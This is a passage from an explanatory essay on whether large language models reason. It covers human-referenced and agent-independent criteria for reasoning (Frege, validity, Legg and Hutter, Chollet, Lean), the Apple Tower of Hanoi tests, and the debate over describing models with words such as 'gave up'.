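The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is the tendency to assume that if a model does as well as people but by a different method, its method can't be general. They sum it up in the slogan "All cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds". The primatologist Frans de Waal coined a related word, "anthropodenial", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to people who dismiss a model's ability because the model doesn't exercise it in a recognisably human way.

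Their main example is a model that adds by a general algorithm that people don't use. For instance, a machine could add hours on a clock face by turning a wheel. Each hour is 30 degrees, so to add 9 and 5 it turns the wheel 270 degrees and then another 150. The total is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, so the pointer stops at 2. Children don't learn to add this way, but the method works for every pair of hours, including pairs the machine hasn't added before. It would be odd to say the machine can't do clock arithmetic just because it never counts or carries.

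A real dispute of this sort concerns grammar. Models now write well-formed sentences and often agree with people about which sentences are acceptable, but many linguists in Chomsky's tradition deny that they have real grammatical competence. These linguists see the models as very large statistical predictors of the next word that lack the internal rules people have. Millière and Rathkopf reply that studies increasingly suggest the networks do represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, though perhaps not by the computations that linguistic theory describes. If competence means having the machinery that a theory attributes to people, models lack it by definition.

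Knowing how a model gets its answers can still be a good reason for doubt. Zhao and colleagues examined the intermediate strings in the letter experiment and found models that got every final answer right while following the operations in the wrong order. That method was not general, because the order matters for most pairs of operations. Millière and Rathkopf don't object to such evidence, only to concluding that a method will fail on new problems merely because it differs from ours.

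### Human abilities as a starting point

Millière and Rathkopf then consider an objection to their own view. People are the only undisputed case of thinking in language, and models learn from text that people wrote, so human thinking may be the best yardstick available. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, include this among the assumptions they want the field to question. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the answer depends on how we use the yardstick. They agree that we presumably have to begin with human abilities. But they adopt the philosopher Alexandria Boyle's idea of "investigative kinds", in which a human ability serves as a template for the search, and a model can have a cognitive ability without matching the template in every respect.

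Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, shows why such a distinction is useful. Rats will free a trapped companion from a cage, even at some disadvantage to themselves, and some researchers see this as empathy. Sceptics reply that real empathy would have to respond specifically to the other animal's distress. If moving away would calm the trapped rat, an empathic rat would move away. Optimists answer that people don't meet this standard, since we sometimes hug an upset friend who would rather be left alone. Both sides accept the same observations, but the argument stalls because they disagree about what empathy requires. Boyle finds the same pattern in disputes over whether AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was creative. The dispute over language models and reasoning closely fits this pattern too.

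Boyle proposes that we treat these as questions about natural kinds, which are categories that match some real structure in the world. A thing can belong to a natural kind however it came about, so a diamond made in a laboratory is still a diamond. On the account she adopts, a category is a natural kind in a field of science if the field can't predict and explain things as well without it. Asking whether a model reasons would then mean asking whether grouping its processes with ours helps us explain and predict what both will do. The answer might differ between fields, since a psychologist who studies how people make mistakes may need a narrower category than an engineer who wants to know which problems a system can solve.

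This makes the idea of a template more precise, because it gives us a reason to keep some features of human reasoning and drop others. Without such a reason, an optimist could drop whatever features a model lacks and claim that the model reasons like a human. Millière and Rathkopf set aside what a system is made of at the outset and look at what it computes and by which steps, since a definition of reasoning that required a brain would rule out language models without any evidence. They expect researchers to revise the list of abilities as they learn more about the mechanisms, and think this could eventually produce categories designed for machines that bear little resemblance to the human ones.

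### When allowances explain away every failure

All this makes it harder, perhaps too hard, to conclude that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf originally defined competence by what a system can do under ideal conditions. In the published article they changed this to "fair testing conditions", partly to exclude lucky cases in which the right answers happen to be very common tokens. They call conditions fair when auxiliary factors don't impede the relevant mechanisms. But an auxiliary factor is something that lowers the score without being part of the competence, so the definition is circular. A defender could insist that a model has the competence and that any test it failed was unfair, just as someone could claim that a stopped clock can tell the time and that its jammed spring is an auxiliary factor.

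A suspected cause of a model's failure can be tested by removing it and seeing whether the score rises. Some defenders of the models said that the Apple puzzles required answers too long for them to write. Marcus accepts that this may be true of some models with twelve disks, which take 4,095 moves. But the models also failed with eight disks, which take 255 moves, well within their limits, so answer length doesn't explain that failure.

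One could also blame occasional slips. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, independently of the others. If it completes the 127 moves for seven disks 80 percent of the time, it should complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 64 percent of the time (0.8^(255/127)). Even if it succeeded only half the time with seven disks, it should succeed about a quarter of the time with eight. Claude's score fell almost to zero, so slips at a constant rate can't fully explain the drop. The rate might rise as the text gets longer, but a defender would need evidence for that as well.

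A higher score is not enough if the change does the task for the model. If a model calls a ready-made program for the Tower of Hanoi, we learn that it can find the program, but perhaps nothing about whether it could have worked out the moves itself. Extra computation raises a similar problem. A program that tried every possible sequence of moves would eventually solve the puzzle, but few people would say it understood the method. So we need some idea of how much computation the task should take before we treat a limit on computation as merely auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf don't provide one, and it is hard to see how anyone could for reasoning in general.

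Researchers should also decide beforehand which version of a test is more demanding. Hu and Frank admit that their idea of a task demand is informal. They expected models to do better when choosing between answers than when producing one, but they cite Peter West and colleagues, who found the opposite across a range of models and tasks. Hu and Frank suggest that this happened because West's group deliberately included very tempting wrong answers. They may be right, but if researchers always decide afterwards that the version with the lower score had the extra demand, no result could count against them. The prediction about smaller models is valuable because it could have failed, and results from one of the four sets of problems did not clearly support it.

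Evidence from inside a network could settle some of these cases, especially claims about interference, but the clearest examples so far involve small networks trained on a single task. Millière and Rathkopf themselves warn that researchers can sometimes decode a mechanism from a large network even though it contributes little to what the network does. To show interference, researchers would have to find the general method and show that it produces right answers once the competing process is removed. Even this would not satisfy Marcus, since a method that rarely affects the output doesn't help someone who needs the answer.

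People and models should get the same allowances. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, discusses a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which is judging other creatures against an inflated idea of human competence. Linguists have long treated people's grammatical slips as irrelevant to whether they know their language, while some expect a model to be nearly perfect before they will say it knows a language. Millière suggests that we might discount some of the model's errors too, if similar obstacles keep it from showing what it can do, or count the human errors, if people's competence is closer to their performance than linguists assume. A researcher who looks for a hidden obstacle whenever a model fails should also look just as hard for hidden help when it succeeds, such as a copy of the test in its training data.

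## The case for criteria that do not depend on who is reasoning

We could first define reasoning and then check whether a particular person, model or program does it, instead of comparing models with people. We already treat arithmetic this way. Seven packs of six pens make 42 pens whoever does the sum, and a teacher can mark the answer without knowing how most people multiply. Supporters of this approach hope that reasoning has a similar standard.

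### Frege on truth and what people take to be true

The logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument for a standard that does not depend on who is reasoning in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He was arguing against psychologism, the view that logic is a part of psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) explains that he thought the phrase "laws of thought" could cause confusion, because a law can describe what happens or prescribe what ought to happen. In his view, logic states laws of truth, which he called "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation". Psychologists can discover the conditions under which people take a judgement to be true, but Frege denied that those conditions determine whether it is true.

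John Stuart Mill treated even the principle of non-contradiction, which says that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, as a generalisation from experience. He thought it came from noticing that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other. Benno Erdmann, the logician whom Frege attacked most sharply, suggested that the laws of logic might hold only for humans. Frege asked what we should say if we met beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Erdmann would have to say that their laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege thought we would have found "a hitherto unknown kind of madness".

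If these beings believe both that it is raining here and that it isn't, one of their beliefs is false, however natural it feels to them to hold both. The same is true of language models. An invalid argument is still invalid even if a model tends to produce it or most people would accept it.

Frege's distinction leaves open whether such beings would be thinking badly or not thinking at all. *Logical Aliens?* (2022) defends his claim that they would be in error. *Logic, Judgment, and Inference* (2018) argues that his attack on psychologism led him to allow for illogical thought, then explores a line of argument from the philosopher Joan Weiner that he should have rejected it. If logic is only a standard of correctness, a model that breaks its laws may still be reasoning, though badly. If obeying those laws is part of what thinking is, a single slip might disqualify both models and people.

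On a milder view, a thinker can make logical mistakes but has to recognise the authority of logic. Similarly, someone who moves a knight wrongly is still playing chess if she takes the move back when her opponent points out the mistake. We could test whether a model corrects its errors when they are pointed out, though it would also have to reject corrections that were wrong.

### Validity and coherence

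An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation where its premises are true. Take the argument "If the pump is on, the light is on; the light is off; so the pump is off." The pump and the light can be on or off in four combinations, and the premises are both true only when the pump and the light are off. The conclusion is also true in that case, so the argument is valid. This definition does not depend on who is reasoning, and anyone can run the check on an argument from any source.

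But validity is a property of arguments, and the dispute is about whatever produces them. A parrot could say "It is raining, so it is raining", which is valid, without reasoning. Much good reasoning is also invalid in this sense. A doctor may be right to infer an infection from a fever and a rash, although the patient could have both without an infection.

Probability theory covers some of these cases. Degrees of belief are coherent if none is below 0, a certainty gets 1, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B can't both be true. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended these rules by showing that anyone who breaks them will regard some set of bets as fair even though it loses money whatever happens. If someone gives a probability of 0.2 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.3 that she is a feminist bank teller, they should be willing to pay 30p for a ticket worth £1 if Linda is a feminist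 bank teller, and to sell for 20p a ticket worth £1 if she is a bank teller. They are then 10p down and can't win it back, because whenever they collect £1 on the ticket they bought, they owe £1 on the ticket they sold.

Beliefs can be coherent without being supported by evidence. A man who is certain that the Moon is made of cheese can be perfectly coherent if he adjusts his other beliefs to fit.

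### Answers that survive irrelevant changes

Another criterion is that a system should keep giving correct answers when someone changes the names, the size of the problem or irrelevant details. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) applied this criterion in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They wrote a puzzle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They then changed only the numbers, keeping both at seven or below, and asked each version at least 30 times.

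GPT-4, a 2023 model, was right almost every time with some numbers and almost never with others. To find out why, Nezhurina and colleagues asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are. That answer is also M + 1, and the models got these questions right whatever the numbers were, so they could add one and count Alice as a girl. Trouble combining those steps might explain a low score on every version of the puzzle, but not a score that varies so much from one set of small numbers to another.

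Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their scores still varied widely on some versions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the newest ones. Later tests would also need new puzzles, because published ones can easily end up in training data. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small model on their own puzzle, its score rose from zero to a strong result.

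The criterion doesn't mention people, but someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant. Changing the number of sisters from three to five leaves this puzzle as easy as before. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi keeps the method the same but makes the solution longer, which is why Nezhurina and colleagues think failures on their puzzle are easier to interpret. People don't fully meet the criterion either, since they do far better on Wason's card task when it is about drinking age.

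### Success across many environments

The most ambitious proposal concerns intelligence in general. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), start from a verbal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

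Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The set E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

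K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

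The formula gives a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it could only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how high people would score, and suspect that we might not score much above some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the definition "non-anthropocentric" but say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

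A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They expected that, for highly intelligent agents, which simple machine was chosen would matter little. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a bad choice can overturn the ranking of agents. For any policy a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left button, the paper describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives another reward once the agent departs from it. On a suitable reference machine, that environment has a very short program and so gets most of the weight. The agent that always presses left then scores close to the maximum, while an agent that is ideal under another machine can score close to the minimum.

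Hutter, who helped invent the measure, concludes with Leike that it is "entirely subjective". We could require a machine that is easy to simulate on some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that we would then have to choose the standard machine.

Even with an agreed machine, the formula would measure success, and reasoning is only one possible cause of success. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, and leave open which abilities an agent needs. They also give an example in which good judgement leads to a worse outcome than poor judgement. A man offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and you get each note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note you have good reason to say yes again, but this time he shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might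 say no and survive.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Process criteria concern how a thinker gets from premises to conclusion. The best known is the philosopher Paul Boghossian's Taking Condition (2014), which says that a thinker who infers something must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. Boghossian uses "inference" to mean reasoning with beliefs, as when you remember that it rained last night and conclude that the streets are wet. Suppose instead that the thought of rain reminds you of your aunt, and you find yourself believing that she will phone today. One belief has caused another, but you haven't inferred that she will phone, because you don't take the rain to support that conclusion.

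The taking condition may be too strong. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, the thinker seems to need another inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and that inference would need its own act of taking, without end. Small children also make inferences, apparently without having any thoughts about support. Wright (2012) concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for everything we ordinarily think we know by inference.

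In later work, Boghossian distinguishes numbered grades of inference. "Inference 1.5" is quick and effortless, as in his rain example. The thinker is aware of the premise and the conclusion but doesn't seem to ask whether the premise supports the conclusion, or to take it that it does. "Inference 1.25" is the kind children make, and his example is a boy who sees his friend's bicycle during a game of hide and seek.

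The Taking Condition isn't restricted to people, but it is hard to test on a machine because we don't know what would count as a model taking one thing to support another. A weaker test looks at how the conclusion depends on the premises. A reasoner should stop drawing the conclusion if we change a premise so that it no longer supports it, and should keep drawing it if we change something that doesn't affect the support. This test is not enough by itself, because a thermostat can pass a version of it without reasoning, by turning the heating off when the room gets warm and ignoring changes that don't affect the temperature.

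### Chollet's reasons for keeping people in the measure

The AI researcher François Chollet accepts that we need an explicit definition of intelligence but thinks it should refer to people. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things, whereas a chess program can play well without such abilities.

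Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two pupils both get 80 percent in a Spanish exam, one after three months of lessons and the other after three years, the first has learned more efficiently, unless she already spoke Italian. Chollet would take account of both her lessons and her Italian, and would give more credit for success on problems less like those she had practised.

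A measure like this needs a stated range of tasks, and Chollet doubts that a universal range makes sense. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A learner can beat chance only by making assumptions that suit its own problems, and he thinks people's assumptions are quite specialised. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a flat map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

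Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale. The puzzles in his own test, ARC, should require only knowledge people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. They avoid language and learned symbols such as arrows.

This is a good argument about general intelligence, but it has less force against the other criteria. Validity involves no average over problems, so the No Free Lunch theorem does not affect it. Chollet uses people to choose the tasks and the assumed knowledge, but he can then measure the efficiency of a person or a machine in the same way. It is doubtful, however, that his measure captures reasoning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency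 shows intelligence. A mathematician who applies a familiar method to a new problem may acquire no new skill, but she is surely reasoning.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has the clearest working standard that does not depend on who did the reasoning. The proof-checking program Lean requires the theorem and the proof to be written in a formal language. A small central part of the program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows by one of a fixed set of rules. The result is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean in this way.

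Lean can only check proofs written in its language. Suppose a company publishes mathematical manuscripts by a language model, and only some come with Lean proofs. A reader who doubts a formally checked result needs to check that the formal statement matches the result in the manuscript, but she doesn't need to trust the model. For the other manuscripts she needs a competent referee, just as she would for a paper by a stranger.

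A checked proof shows that the argument is correct, but not that whatever produced it was reasoning. A short program could generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and run each one through the proof checker Lean. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of any statement that has one. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that we want a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call this reasoning. Similarly, someone who only wants correct theorems can accept a checked proof without deciding whether reasoning produced it.

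### A person, a model and a ten-line program

To compare the criteria, suppose that three candidates have to solve the Tower of Hanoi. One is a person who understands the usual method, another is a reasoning model, and the third is this program:

```
def solve(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    solve(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
    print("Move disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
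    solve(n - 1, spare, goal, start)

pegs = input("Start, goal and spare peg: ").split()
disks = int(input("Number of disks: "))
solve(disks, *pegs)
```

If the user enters A, C and B as the pegs and 2 as the number of disks, the program moves the small disk from A to B, the large one from A to C, and the small one from B to C.

| Criterion | Person | Reasoning model | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
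| Every step follows the rules | Usually, with slips in long solutions | On small puzzles; mid-2025 models failed on large ones | Always |
| Coherent probabilities | Often not | Needs testing | Does not apply |
| Success survives changes of name and size | Yes, but with more slips | Not with many more disks, in mid-2025 tests | Yes |
| Success in many environments | Many, but nobody has a score | Many that involve text, but nobody has a score | One puzzle |
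| Takes the premises to support the conclusion | Yes, if she understands the method | Disputed | No |

We can prove that the program is right for any number of disks. It is right for zero disks, because there is nothing to move. If it is right for some number of disks, it is also right for one more, because it moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the smaller ones back on top. But we supply this argument, and the program contains only the instructions that the argument justifies. The person can give the argument herself, and a model can write it out too, though what it writes may not reflect how it chooses its moves.

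A language model's probabilities for the next token always add up to one, because the last step of the calculation ensures it. But these are probabilities of pieces of text, so they don't show whether the model is coherent about Linda. To find that out, we would have to ask it about her in several ways and compare the answers.

The program's success with names and sizes is also partly due to the person using it. Irrelevant details can't mislead the program because it has no way to take them in. If the puzzle came as a paragraph about a monk, a temple and some golden disks, somebody would first have to pick out the number of disks and the pegs, and that step might be the one that most resembles reasoning. Chollet would also point out that the programmer supplied the whole method, so the program has acquired no skill.

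Few people would call the program a reasoner, even though it does better than the person on two of the criteria. Goedecke would say that it computes, because it follows a set procedure and never considers another approach. But some Sudoku programs try a digit, continue until they reach a contradiction, and then go back to try another, so they do consider alternatives and change direction. Goedecke could reply that the order in which they try digits is itself a set procedure. However, a language model also performs a fixed calculation for every token, apart from a random choice among the likely ones. Goedecke therefore needs a reason to describe the model by its text, which weighs several approaches, rather than by its arithmetic, which follows a procedure.

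I think the program's narrowness is a better explanation of our reluctance.

A person who had memorized this one recipe, but could neither explain it nor adapt it to a fourth peg, would hardly seem to be reasoning about the puzzle either.

### The limits of finite reasoners

Goedecke doubts that any of this will produce a satisfactory definition. He says philosophers have no agreed account of ideal reasoning and that every candidate has serious problems. One problem is that nobody could meet the ideal. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered someone using a truth table to check that her beliefs are consistent. With 138 independent beliefs, the table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A machine that checked a billion billion rows a second would need roughly 800,000 times the age of the universe. Faster methods exist, but no known method is fast in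 every case.

In response, Cherniak proposed a weaker standard, which requires a minimally rational agent to make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that would be useful to it, and to remove some of the inconsistencies in its beliefs. This standard still doesn't refer to people, and machines need it too. Even at a billion moves a second, the ten-line program would take nearly 600 years to print the moves for 64 disks.

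### What logic leaves open

Gilbert Harman raised a different difficulty in *Change in View* (1986). Logic determines what follows from what, but not what to believe. Suppose you believe that the shop is open on Mondays and that today is Monday. It follows that the shop is open. But if you find it shut, you should give up one of those beliefs rather than conclude that it is open, and logic doesn't determine which one. Nor should you infer everything that follows from what you believe. "It is Monday" implies endlessly many things that nobody has any reason to think about, such as "It is Monday or Paris is in Spain".

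Given Harman's point, validity can't be a complete account of reasoning, but it can still be part of one. Someone who knows the shop is shut and still holds both earlier beliefs has made a mistake, even if there is more than one way to correct it. Proof checking avoids this difficulty because the author has already chosen the theorem and the steps. Choosing them is a large part of mathematicians' work, and Lean doesn't measure how well they choose.

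### Disputes over the right norm

Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about which norms apply. Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed errors come from applying a narrow norm to an ambiguous question. In ordinary English "probable" can mean something like "plausible", and on some theories probability doesn't apply to a single case such as Linda's. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler instead asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and the share who made the error fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten.

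This is a strong objection to some of the experiments, but not to the idea of a common standard. Gigerenzer and his opponents agree that there can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, but disagree about what the participants took the question to mean. We would have to settle the same issue before marking a model's answer.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen presented a more fundamental challenge in 1981. He argued that we discover the norms of reasoning by collecting ordinary people's intuitions about particular cases and organizing them into a system. If so, experiments can't show that people's underlying competence is faulty, because the norms come from that competence. An apparent mistake must be due to some other factor, or the experimenter must have the wrong norm. On this view, a standard that appears to be independent of people is a systematic description of their intuitions.

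Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked to individual differences for evidence about whether the textbook norms were right. In work they brought together in 2000, students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, were more likely to give the textbook answer to many of the disputed problems, including the abstract card task. They argued that it would be odd for abler students to follow the textbook norm more often if it were wrong. The pattern was different on some problems about base rates, and they thought the usual norm might be inappropriate there. Their argument is reasonable, but it can't fully answer Cohen, because it relies on the judgement of able people to choose the norm.

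In reply to Mill, Frege granted that we may need experience to learn mathematics but denied that experience justifies it. Similarly, the laws of logic need not be about our intuitions, even if we learn them by consulting our intuitions. Astronomers rely on their eyes, but the orbit of Mars does not depend on eyesight. Cohen could answer that astronomers can check their eyes against other instruments, whereas Frege himself admitted that the most basic laws of logic have no further logical justification. The dispute about the source of the norms therefore remains open, but it matters less for marking a model's argument, because both sides would normally use the same rule.

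### Human choices and graded criteria

Someone has to choose the criteria, and so far only people have, but that doesn't automatically make the results relative to people. A committee chose the length of the metre, but its choice doesn't affect how long a table is. Whether results are relative to people depends on how much another reasonable choice of criteria would change them. Replacing Lean with another sound proof checker should not affect whether a theorem is provable in ordinary mathematics, whereas a different reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula can reverse the ranking of two agents. Tests that make irrelevant changes to a problem fall between these cases, because people mostly, but not always, agree on which changes are irrelevant.

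Many of these difficulties become easier if reasoning comes in degrees. Cherniak's minimal agent and Boghossian's numbered inferences already suggest that it does, and Chollet describes general intelligence as a spectrum. We could replace the question of whether a model reasons with three others: over what range of problems do its answers stay correct when irrelevant details change, how much help did it have from its designers or training data, and how closely do its conclusions depend on its premises? People would do well on most of these measures, though not perfectly. The Hanoi program would score perfectly for reliability on one puzzle but close to zero for range.

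Grades also leave open how much is enough, so two people could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether to call it a reasoner. Adding the grades together would require weights. An engineer who wants a dependable tool would probably give most of the weight to reliability, while a psychologist might care more about how the system reached its answers.

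## The case against describing models with mental and emotional words

Critics complain that mental and emotional words credit models with feelings and intentions that nobody has measured. In reporting Apple's puzzle tests, Shojaee and colleagues called the fall in thinking tokens on large puzzles a reduction in "reasoning effort". In mid-June, Tech Brew (2025) wrote that the models "seemed to give up", and Zhao and colleagues used the same verb in August. mathbabe's blog post *We should not describe LRMs as thinking* (2025) objected to applying an even more common word, "thinking", to large reasoning models (LRMs).

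### What "gave up" adds to a token count

If a friend says she gave up on a crossword, we learn that she was trying to finish it, found it hard, got discouraged and decided to stop. We also assume she could have carried on, because she wouldn't say she gave up if she had fallen asleep. A researcher learns none of this from counting a model's thinking tokens. Suppose a model writes 12,000 tokens about one puzzle and 7,000 about a larger one. Discouragement might explain the difference, but so might training that happened to favour short answers to very long problems. A model could have that habit without any aim or sense of difficulty.

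"Willingness" raises the same problem. Someone who says that a model can write out 1,023 moves but lacks the willingness is saying that it has a will, and that the will explains the failure.

Mental and emotional words can also assume an answer to the question an experiment was meant to test. The Apple group wanted to know how well models carry out long procedures. Saying that the models were "unwilling" to carry them out implies that they could have. "Unable" has the same problem, although it doesn't describe a feeling, because a fall in the number of tokens doesn't show inability either. A neutral report would say that the models wrote less and got the answer wrong.

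The critics can make their case without proving that models have no feelings, because the token count could be the same whether or not the model felt anything.

### Three accounts of the same puzzles

People on both sides of the dispute over the Apple paper use words of this kind. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple extracted the candidate solutions from Claude's chains of thought, noted where each one appeared, and checked it with a simulator. On easy puzzles, the right solution often appeared early and wrong ones followed. They call this "overthinking", a word they take from earlier papers and put in quotation marks. On the hardest puzzles, they write, the model often "fixates" on an early wrong answer and wastes the rest of its tokens.

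A person who fixates on an idea can't let go of it. To test for something similar in a model, researchers could remove the early answer and see whether the later text changed. The position and correctness of the candidate solutions don't show what kept the model from finding a better one. Writers have also used both "fixate" and "give up" for failures on large puzzles, although fixating means persisting too long and giving up means not persisting enough. "Reasoning effort" is less troublesome because a reader can substitute the number of thinking tokens.

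In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen (2025) replied that the tests did not distinguish models that cannot solve a puzzle from models that "choose not to enumerate exhaustively". His evidence included a line that a model wrote when someone else repeated the test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen took this to show that models understand the pattern and "choose to truncate output".

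His argument relies heavily on the word "choose". In an earlier version, he calculated that the models would run out of room at about seven disks, close to where they began to fail. After readers corrected an assumption, the limit rose to 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point where most models failed. Lawsen kept his conclusion, inferring that the models were "making a decision to terminate output" early. But the same gap would appear if the models couldn't solve the larger puzzles. The line about stopping is better evidence, though it comes from a single output, and people often write such lines when they abbreviate a list. Lawsen also says that Claude Opus did most of the writing, so the claim about choosing may have come from the model.

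Goedecke tried some of the Apple prompts on DeepSeek-R1, which shows its full chain of thought. With ten disks, the model generated text describing writing out all the moves by hand as "impossible", then searched for a shortcut. With fewer disks, he reports, the model "grumbles a bit" before it starts, in sentences such as "hmm, this is going to be tedious". He writes that "all we know is that the models don't want to" complete the thousand moves, and concedes that nobody knows whether DeepSeek-R1 could.

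Goedecke is right to concede this, but it is odd to claim we know what the models want. We could test whether a model can finish by looking for a prompt or further training that gets it to do so. It is much less clear how to test whether it wants to. People write "tedious" before long calculations, and a model that has learned from their text may write it too, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to boredom. Goedecke puts "gives up" in quotation marks the first time he uses it, but later drops them.

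### McDermott and Dijkstra

Computer scientists were having this argument long before language models. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for using what he called wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives part of a program as a reminder of its job, and it doesn't affect how the computer works. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine explains that wishful mnemonics describe what the programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does.

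McDermott gave the example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces his complaint that, until proven innocent, this researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implements part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) gives another of McDermott's examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If we rename the second term G1073, it is no longer obvious that the program knows anything about happiness.

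We can apply the same test to the puzzle results. Let G0034 be the number of tokens a model writes before its answer. G0034 rose and later fell as the puzzles grew. A reader will want to know why it fell, but may think they already know if we say instead that the model gave up.

The test puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the word, but it can't show that the word is wrong. A calculator's addition routine would look just as mysterious if we renamed it G0035, but it would still add. McDermott allowed for this when he invited the researcher to convince people without help from the name. Melanie Mitchell, another AI researcher, revived his phrase in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and applied it to tests whose names suggest they measure "reading comprehension" or "language understanding".

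Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, objected to human words for machines more generally. In *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), a lunch talk to philosophers, he said the habit was so widespread that many of his colleagues didn't realise "how pernicious it is". He disliked hearing that programs were "trying to do things" or "wanting to do things", mainly because such talk encourages programmers to imagine themselves in the program's place and follow it step by step as it runs. Dijkstra wanted them to prove from the program's text what would hold on every run. The proof that the ten-line program solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks is a small example, since it doesn't involve tracing the program through a particular game.

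In 1989 he went further and proposed fining faculty members five dollars each time they used such language, as Nevin Pratt (2002) recalled on a programmers' mailing list. In the same essay he complained about the word "bug", because it suggests that a fault crept in by itself when the programmer made it. This complaint applies rather well to "the model gave up", which draws attention away from the people who trained the model. His main argument applies less well, because nobody can yet prove what a large language model will do by examining its parameters, and researchers mostly have to watch it run.

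### How common the words are

Ibrahim and Cheng have tried to count how often researchers write this way. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, they use a measure called AnthroScore, which Cheng had developed with other colleagues. It hides the name of the system in a sentence and asks RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in missing words, how probable various pronouns are in the gap. The score is

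A = log( [P(he) + P(she)] / P(it) ).

In the sentence "The model gives up on long puzzles," if "he" and "she" together had a probability of 0.3 in place of "the model", and "it" had 0.2, the score would be log 1.5, or about 0.4. A sentence that scores above zero counts as anthropomorphic, and Ibrahim and Cheng count an abstract (a paper's opening summary) as anthropomorphic if it has at least one such sentence.

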